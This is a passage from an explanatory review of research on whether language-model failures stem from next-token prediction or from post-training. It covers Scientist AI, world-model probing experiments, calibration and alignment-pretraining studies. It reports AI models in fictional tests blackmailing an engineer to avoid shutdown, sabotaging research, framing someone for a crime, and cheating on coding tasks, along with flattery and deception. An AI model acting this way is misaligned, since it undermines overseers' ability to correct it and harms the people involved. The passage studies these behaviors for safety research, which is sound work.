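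| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% score is closer to random choice than to a strong preference for misconduct. Adding bad examples made little difference, and none on the held-back scenarios. Removing existing writing about AI helped in both columns, which is better evidence that such writing does harm. Adding good examples helped much more. The reported margins of error come from varying the prompt wording, not from repeating the training, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

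The benefit of good examples persisted through later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can correct a behavior more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. Adding good examples only during the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

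All four models learned by next-token prediction, so the differences between them came from the choice of text. A developer worried about imitated motives could therefore start by changing the data.

### Human decency and acting a part

People also write honest, kind and self-sacrificing things, and a model may imitate those. The experiment with good examples supports this objection, since adding about 1% more text eliminated most of the bad choices, although other AI models, not people, wrote the examples.

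Hubinger and colleagues reach the opposite practical conclusion to Bengio's. They consider careful conditioning of predictive models the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, as long as the models predict people and not malicious AIs. They also think developers are more likely to succeed in training a system that only predicts than one that reliably pursues a more complicated goal.

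Bengio's side can accept that most human writing is harmless. Users keep finding prompts that defeat safety training, and a rare failure matters more in a powerful system that many people use. If one conversation in a million brought out a malicious character, a service with a billion conversations a day would have a thousand of these daily.

Another objection is that playing a character doesn't show that a model shares the character's motives, just as an actor who plays Macbeth need not want a throne. According to *Simulators*, a network would simulate an agent with the opposite goals just as readily. Some readers took the essay to imply a hidden creature wearing masks, but a reply to the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* points out that Janus was looking for a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask". Tice and colleagues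 likewise say their scenarios measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave.

The distinction may not matter much for safety, because a model playing a fictional blackmailer can send real emails if it has access to an email account. Bengio replies similarly in his September essay, writing that "seek" and "try" are shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. His argument concerns outputs and training, so it would still apply if the systems had no inner life.

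This reply works, but it leaves open how stable the behavior is. A person's motive usually persists when the subject changes, while a role someone is playing can end with the scene. Consistent misbehavior across unrelated prompts would be much stronger evidence for Bengio's worry than a single alarming transcript. Emergent misalignment is evidence of this kind, but it appeared after researchers fine-tuned models on bad behavior, so it does not show that ordinary pretraining produces a stable malicious character.

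### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor could also develop a motive that no human writer had. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the system's expected loss is 0.20 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second. Training that rewarded accuracy after publication would favor the forecast that causes the bank run, because it makes the outcome more predictable.

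Ordinary pretraining does not reward this, because the text exists before the model predicts it. If an old newspaper reports that the bank survived, no prediction can change the report. Under teacher forcing, the model's predictions do not even affect its next input. *Simulators* cites this as a reason why pretraining gives a model no direct incentive to control its prompts.

Developers could bring the incentive back by selecting the model versions whose published forecasts proved most accurate, or by using reinforcement learning on real-world results. Text from a deployed model can end up in a later model's training data, but the earlier model's training is over by then, so it can't reward that model for making the text easier to predict.

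A model could develop a motive that its training did not reward. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor is "myopic", meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible without trying to make later ones easier. Training on fixed text does not directly reward a model for making later predictions easier, but they treat it as an open question whether such training produces a myopic model.

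### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to train a system to explain what people write instead of continuing it. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model proposes cause-and-effect theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Bayes' rule determines how much weight each theory gets:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

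The first factor favors short theories. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less probable.

Scientist AI would record "someone wrote X" as an observation and treat "X is true" as one possible cause of it. Suppose that four of ten web pages name Canberra as Australia's capital and six name Sydney. A next-token predictor with no other information would favor Sydney. Scientist AI would compare how well each answer explains the pages. Perhaps 60% of writers would name Sydney by mistake if the capital were Canberra, because Sydney is bigger, but only 5% would name Canberra if the capital were Sydney. The ten pages are then about 260 times more likely if the capital is Canberra.

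This answer depends on the invented error rates and on the pages being independent, but real pages are often copied from one another. The system would also have to learn how writers go wrong, mostly from other writing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, assume that factual explanations will usually be favored because one fact can account for what many people say. They acknowledge that this needs testing.

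The same method is meant to keep the system from acquiring human motives. The system treats a blackmail letter as evidence that someone wrote it, and is never trained to write the next line. It could still predict what a blackmailer would do, so a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking for the next step and carrying out the answers. The 2025 paper proposes using Scientist AI itself to block dangerous questions and answers.

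The 2026 paper adds a formal safety argument. It requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards the system for what happens after it releases a prediction. In the bank example, the system would estimate the effect of publishing each forecast, and separate code with rules that people can inspect would choose between them. Its main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

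The paper defines R by grouping randomly initialized predictors by their loss, finding the share of dangerous ones in each group, and taking the largest share. C is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any group. The theorem follows in a few lines from these definitions, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are actually small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental health chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them. They call this calculation illustrative and do not assume independence. Independence is doubtful because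 one false belief, such as that encouragement never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. The share of predictors that make every error might then be closer to 1%. A predictor with such a belief might count as honestly mistaken, but the users would still be harmed.

The paper does not report a trained Scientist AI. It says what converting ordinary text into "someone wrote X" statements must achieve but gives no algorithm, and it leaves experiments to future work. It does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety", a much stronger claim than a theorem with untested assumptions can support.

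Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the work, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. The 2025 paper's short-term plan was to make such a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. That model would already have been trained to imitate human text, which Bengio's long-term design is supposed to avoid.

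## Do models trained on text learn more than word patterns?

Several of the arguments so far depend on what a network learns in order to predict text. Bender and her coauthors think it learns how words combine. Hubinger's and Bengio's groups expect a strong predictor to represent the writer's aims and circumstances as well. Researchers can test this by examining a network's internal states and by giving it tasks where common word patterns lead to wrong answers.

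Bender denies that "stochastic parrot" was a hypothesis that such experiments could refute, but some of her other claims can be tested. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to asking a Magic 8 Ball. As a claim about how often models are right, this is false. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the hard factual questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, which a Magic 8 Ball would not do. She may mean only that nothing in the process aims at truth, but a process without aims can still be right for reasons other than chance, as a sundial is when it tells the time.

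### A strong claim and a weak one

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Some are about accountability or consciousness, and others are strong or weak claims about what a network has learned.

The strong claim is that everything a model does comes from surface regularities, such as which words tend to follow which. If so, researchers should find no internal representation of the things a text describes, and models should fail when the right answer is an unlikely string of words. The weak claim is that models learn more than this, but unevenly. If so, their accuracy should depend on how common the task and the answer are in their training text, and their internal representation of the world should be unreliable in unfamiliar cases.

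Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, come close to the strong claim. A person who comes home to a wet lawn may infer that it rained. A language model can offer the same explanation, but in their view it does so because people's writing contains many such explanations. They describe the process as "driven solely by data correlations", and add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrological answers. That is probably true, but a person who had read only astrology might also give astrological answers.

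*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the critique. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. A language model with a limited context fits this definition if the state is all the text in the context. Højer concludes that apparent reasoning consists of statistical regularities in how the model maps contexts to next tokens.

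A language model can correctly be described as a Markov chain, but that description rules out very little. A chess program with limited memory is also a Markov chain, and it still keeps track of the board. No network could store a table of what follows every possible context, so a language model has to calculate the probabilities somehow, and the dispute is about what it calculates.

### What a network keeps track of

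Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own color. A written record of a game lists only the squares played. It does not include the colors of the discs on the board, which determine the legal next moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random games of Othello. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. Its predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, they removed every game with one particular opening move from the training data. A quarter of the test games began with that move, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

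They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. The best probes misidentified the state of a square (empty, black or white) 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for probes trained on a network with random parameters.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal numbers to change the color of a disc. The edits reduced the average difference between the model's predicted moves and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.68 squares to 0.12. They worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

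This is strong evidence against the strong claim, because the model learned something not stated in the text and used it to make predictions. It answers Bender and Koller less completely, since nothing connects the model's internal board to physical discs, and their octopus could have learned the same structure by listening to two people call out their moves.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) ran a similar experiment with programs in Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. Each training example gave several pairs of before-and-after grids, followed by a program that turned each first grid into the second. The text never showed where the robot was partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new problems, and probes could recover the robot's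 state at intermediate steps.

One objection is that the probe might have computed the robot's state itself from program text stored in the network. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions, so that a command to turn one way meant another, and trained new probes to find the robot's state under the altered meanings. If the network had stored only the program's text, the new probes should have done equally well. They did noticeably worse, which suggests that the network had represented what the original instructions do.

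Jin and Rinard's result does not quite contradict Bender and Koller's Java example, in which a model is trained on code with no record of what it does, because Jin and Rinard's model was also trained on inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller accept as partial grounding. But those inputs and outputs were tokens in a text, and the model learned from them by next-token prediction to represent steps that no one had written down.

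The Othello and Karel models had no reinforcement learning, yet they did more than the parrot metaphor allows, although on very narrow tasks. This makes it harder to accept Kempt and Lavie's view, in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), that the metaphor suited models trained only to predict text and lost its relevance when reasoning models began to build on their own output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the internal workings of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This suggests that the model did not rely only on a strong association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin",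 which might otherwise have explained its original answer.

The researchers also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a test on 25 poems, inserting a new target word made the line end with that word about 70% of the time. The model looked ahead to the end of a line, although training on one token at a time had failed to make models look ahead in the path-star task.

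The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the planning came from pretraining. Another of their examples is more favorable to the critics. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It seems to have drawn this explanation from text about arithmetic rather than from the calculation it had performed.

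### Languages that nobody has written

Zimmerman argued in 2024 that models can learn a lot from how symbols are distributed. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested what happens when the usual distribution leads to the wrong answer. They gave models the rules of invented languages but no examples of the output. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step thinking, and the base model of Llama 3, with 50 runs of each task.

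In the first test, a language used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". A model might use these pairs just because they appeared in its prompt. So the researchers also listed them in a prompt that asked for an ordinary English story. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in each story that came from the list:

| Model | English story, no list | English story, with the list | Story in the invented language |
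|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Llama 3, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Showing the model the letter pairs had little effect unless it was also instructed to use them. This is only moderate evidence against the strong claim, because a request for an ordinary English story is also a cue to use ordinary English spelling.

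A second language required an extra, irrelevant verb beside each main verb. When the researchers also told the models that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced less similar pairs. Verbs in the same English sentence strongly tend to be related, so the models were following an instruction that went against a common pattern in text.

The translation tasks are the most informative because they have an answer key. In one task, the ending "-qw" marks the past in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. About 15 such rules apply at once. Every model's answers were closer to the key than random strings were, but a model could do that well just by copying pieces of the prompt.

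A harder version removed that shortcut by using answers that shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and occasionally matched an answer key exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. The researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. It is very hard to see how surface regularities could produce the exact matches.

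Zimmerman and colleagues also reject the strong claim for base models, but their evidence is weak. Llama 3 is the only base model in the study, and its use of the rare letter pairs in the invented language did not differ reliably from its use when the prompt merely listed them. It may have failed because a base model often continues a prompt instead of following its instructions. The other models had all received further training, so the study cannot separate what they learned through prediction from what they learned later.

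The results also fit the weak claim. The models did worse at writing in rare letter pairs than at the double-verb tasks, even though the letter-pair task involves essentially one rule and the double-verb tasks involve two or three. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that models have trouble when they cannot use familiar words in familiar ways.

### Proofs

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, and many papers had assumed it. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model that only repeated what researchers usually write about 3-SAT would have restated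 the hypothesis instead of refuting it.

A checker can reject bad ideas but can't supply good ones, so a skeptic wouldn't explain much by saying that such systems make a huge number of guesses and a checker picks out the one that works. For example, researchers used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up by brute force.

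It is harder to say how much of what models learn comes from next-token prediction. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models produce candidate explanations without testing them against reality, unless developers attach other systems, which they say "only proves the point". A proof checker is such a system, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers builds a checker into training. According to a note added to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, made a related distinction in a 2026 blog post, writing that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots.

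Experiments on published models give a rough idea of how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning alone raised its base model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, so most of the success on a single attempt depended on the later training. But Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models, when allowed many attempts at each problem, could solve as many problems as versions with reinforcement learning, or more. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. Reinforcement learning had made the models produce the right reasoning more often, but they were already capable of it after pretraining.

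This may not be true of the systems behind the 2026 proofs, which came after another year of progress in training. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Anthropic's internal model. The proofs therefore refute the claim that AI systems built on language models can only recombine familiar wording, but they are poor evidence about what models learn from prediction alone. The small Othello and Karel models provide better evidence about that.

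### Where familiarity still matters

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that one can predict a language model's mistakes from the task it was trained on. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely.

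Bayes' rule explains why a good predictor would make such mistakes. Suppose a model decodes the letters imperfectly, and its result fits the right phrase ten times as well as a similar but more common phrase. If the common phrase appears a hundred times as often in text, the odds favor it ten to one, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. If the result fitted the right phrase a thousand times as well, the right phrase would get the 91%. More reliable decoding therefore reduces the effect of phrase frequency, but doesn't remove it until the decoding is nearly perfect.

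Later tests fit this pattern. When GPT-4 worked through the cipher step by step, its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the answer was. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning. It did much better than GPT-4 throughout, but it still scored 92% on the most probable messages and 47% on the least probable. Both models are now old, and a current model could do so well on easy ciphers that any remaining effect would be invisible.

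Højer proposes a more general test, which measures how much a model's predictions change between logically equivalent prompts. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10% after one wording of a question about Australia's capital, and 70% and 30% after another. The distance between the predictions is 0.2, and for a perfectly consistent reasoner it would be 0. He reports no experiments. A distance above 0 would not distinguish models from people, who often change their choices when the same options are reworded.

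### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. The models nearly always gave a legal next turn, so an ordinary test would suggest they had learned the street map.

The researchers then tested for consistency. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same turns should be possible afterward. If they end at different intersections, some sequence of turns should be possible from only one of them. The models often failed both tests. The map that the researchers reconstructed from a model's output included streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others. Because of these errors, forcing a detour on 1% of turns reduced one model's share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

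All these models learned by next-token prediction, but their results depended heavily on the training data. A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello, where a model trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. Shortest routes and championship games cover only a small part of what is possible, so a model can predict them well without learning the rest.

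In a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

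The failure is less surprising than it sounds, since Kepler could predict the positions of planets without knowing Newton's law. Predicting legal moves in Othello, however, depends on knowing the colors of the discs. Together, these experiments suggest that a model learns a hidden state to the extent that it helps predict the training data, though sometimes a collection of shortcuts helps just as much. These results support the weak claim, but they also mean that one cannot infer a coherent world model from good predictions alone.

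### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Current models still make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst.

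Occasional slips, rather than a failure to understand 14% of the questions, could explain the lower figure. A model with an independent 3% chance of a slip on each try would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. People make slips too, but a company that runs the same task thousands of times a day needs to know about errors whatever their cause.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on this exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. These errors are a real weakness, but they are poor evidence about whether predicting text teaches a model more than word patterns. If anything, they fit Bender and Koller's view that knowing how people write about things is different from being able to identify them.

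### What the tests can settle

In March 2025, Bender publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that machine understanding is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, based on data that companies don't hide. She added that testing a system with text inputs and outputs only shows how closely it models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, but thought people could judge it by questioning a system in depth.

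The Othello and Karel experiments largely answer her objections, because the researchers created the training data themselves and examined and altered internal states instead of relying on output. The strong claim is therefore false as a general statement about next-token prediction. The 2021 paper's claim that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" is also false, if a representation of an Othello board counts as a model of the world. The weak claim has held up better, although its best evidence comes from older or smaller models and the effect shrinks as models improve.

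Bender et al. (2021) also said that a language model's text is not grounded in a model of the reader's state of mind. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used probes to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and wealth from the internal states of a Llama 2 chatbot, and altering those states changed its answers. This is some model of the reader, though a rough guess about someone's education is much less than a grasp of what they are thinking.

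None of these experiments shows communicative intent. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose earlier words to reach "rabbit", but doing so doesn't require an intention to tell anyone about a rabbit. Researchers could look for a more relevant kind of planning, in which a model chooses words because of what a reader will come to believe. Critics who define intent by what a system does would have to accept such planning as evidence, but those who think intent requires consciousness, or responsibility for what one says, would not.

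Salvaggio gives the example of a chatbot that checks a live timetable to find out whether a train has left. He grants that this makes the chatbot more useful, but thinks it changes little about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text. A passenger who reads the timetable at home also gets the train's position as text. The passenger has seen trains and wants to catch one, but neither makes the timetable more informative. Better probes of the model would not settle who should pay for the next ticket if the chatbot gives the wrong time and the passenger misses the train.

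## Which failures come from prediction and which from later training?

Every commercial chatbot goes through both pretraining and post-training, so a fault in its answers could come from either. Comparing finished products rarely reveals which, because companies' models differ in size, pretraining text, fine-tuning data and rewards all at once. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. If a rival model cheated less, any of these differences could explain it.

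Researchers can learn more by changing one stage of training and keeping the rest fixed. They can post-train one base model in several ways and see which failures change, or vary the pretraining text or objective and give every resulting model the same post-training. Under both accounts, base models should behave badly, so researchers need to look at how the behavior changes in response to training. If next-token prediction leaves a model without some ability, rewarding better behavior should help little, and changing pretraining should help more. If the model has the ability but was trained toward a different goal, a small amount of training toward the right goal should fix the failure, and training toward another wrong goal could cause new ones.

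A remedy can work without showing what caused the failure. For example, post-training can teach a model to decline questions about strangers' birthdays, even though the model learned to guess the answers during pretraining.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Overconfidence is the best-documented failure that post-training introduces. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report compares the base model with the finished one on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The next token in such an exam is the letter of the right answer, so a model with calibrated token probabilities also has calibrated confidence in its answers.

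OpenAI measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model is right 70% of the time when it is 80% confident, the gap for that group is 0.10. The error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the finished model, about ten times as large. The models' knowledge hardly differed, since the base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0% on the multiple-choice parts of a wider set of exams.

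Post-training can make a model's probabilities misstate its uncertainty even when the reward is fair. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, matching how often each is right. Reinforcement learning then gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so A earns 0.6 points on average and B earns 0.4. If the penalty for departing from the original model has a strength of β = 0.1, the exp(r/β) rule raises the probability of A to about 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The model gets more questions right by choosing the likelier answer more often, but its probabilities no longer reflect how uncertain it should be.

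A biased reward makes this worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, because chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

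Studies of open models have found similar damage. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 by rewording each question. Wording explains all the variation in a model's answers if the model always answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another, and none of it if the model gives each city half the time under both wordings. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model than in the base model. The base model was already well calibrated on single wordings, so rewording the questions did little to improve its calibration.

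*BaseCal* (2026) follows OLMo 2 through its post-training stages and uses the base model as a guide to correct the later versions' overconfidence. The correction uses the later model's internal states, which suggests that post-training distorts how a model expresses uncertainty without erasing the information about that uncertainty.

Some overconfidence may still come from imitation. When researchers ask chatbots to state their confidence in words, it also tends to be too high, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a possible explanation, that models copy how people express certainty. Imitating human writing could therefore inflate a chatbot's stated confidence even if its rewards are what inflate its token probabilities.

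### Putting preferences into pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) changed pretraining rather than later training. They pretrained models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and used automatic scorers to identify toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. Conditional training worked best overall of the five methods they compared. It labels each piece of training text as good or bad according to its score, and the model learns to predict the text given the label. To generate text, a developer supplies the "good" label.

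Conditional training reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten, and the models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tasks. Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the usual way and then fine-tuned them on the same kind of feedback, but this worked much less well. They describe the usual order as learning unwanted behavior and then unlearning it.

The same method could in principle work for facts. If a scorer labels 90% of the correct sentences "good" and only 10% of the wrong ones in the corpus that names Canberra as Australia's capital 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, a well-fitted model gives "Canberra" a probability of about 93% after the "good" label. The mistakes can stay in the corpus because the label separates them from the rest.

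The training loss is still cross-entropy on the next token, so for toxic text, the result is evidence against imitating everything indiscriminately, but not against next-token prediction itself. Much of the difficulty also shifts to designing the scorer. If the scorer penalizes any mention of marginalized groups, as Bender and colleagues warned, the model will tend to leave those groups out of "good" text.

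Later projects have tried to teach preferences through whole documents. Tice and colleagues found that training on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems greatly reduced a small model's bad choices. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues tested some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on documents about AI systems that behave well and another on documents about AI systems that behave badly, using 230,000 documents for each. A third copy got no extra documents. All three then went through the same post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training that could have hidden the differences.

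On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst. Most of the difference disappeared in more realistic conversations. The copy with bad examples did better on a benchmark that measures concern for people's long-term well-being, but worse on a test that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. On every conversation test, both copies did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

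If models simply copied the AI characters they read about, the bad examples should have done harm. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehavior a more prominent topic, which would make it easier to correct with reinforcement learning. The documents may also have been too few or come too late in training. Still, the experiment makes it harder to blame a modern chatbot's misconduct on science fiction.

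### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Anthropic's training for good behavior might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or training on other tasks might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, might not have prepared the models for situations such as controlling an email account. A model in that situation might have treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in safety training is largely responsible.

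They first tried the direct remedy, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra fine-tuning | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
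| Assistant resists and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a set of text 28 times larger about the assistant's own temptations, even though they were less like the tests. They also did best on a separate audit of a wider range of misbehavior. Their quality mattered a great deal. Misbehavior was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

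Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training a model on situations like those used to test it. Anthropic had trained it on temptations similar to those in a blackmail test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such temptations. A developer who relied on the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

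To examine the role of pretraining, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not specifically cover blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a test gave the AI character a different name. This would be expected if safety training had improved the behavior of a character called Claude and left other AI characters as pretraining had made them.

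These experiments make the gap explanation plausible but only partly rule out the alternatives. Misbehavior kept falling during reinforcement learning, which Kutasov and colleagues take as evidence against both other explanations. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the side effects of training on mathematics or coding tasks. OpenAI's experiment used such tasks, and during reinforcement learning, alignment improved on every conversation test except blackmail.

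Google DeepMind's interpretability team also isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, by giving the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and comparing them with the released versions. The two versions of each model behaved much alike in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful and harmless requests, and in how often they cheated on a programming task. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to explain little of Gemini's behavior on these tests, though the comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. The team does not claim that the same is true of other models, and in Olmo 3, reinforcement learning did make the model agree with users more often.

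Targeted post-training can work well on failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on larger models.

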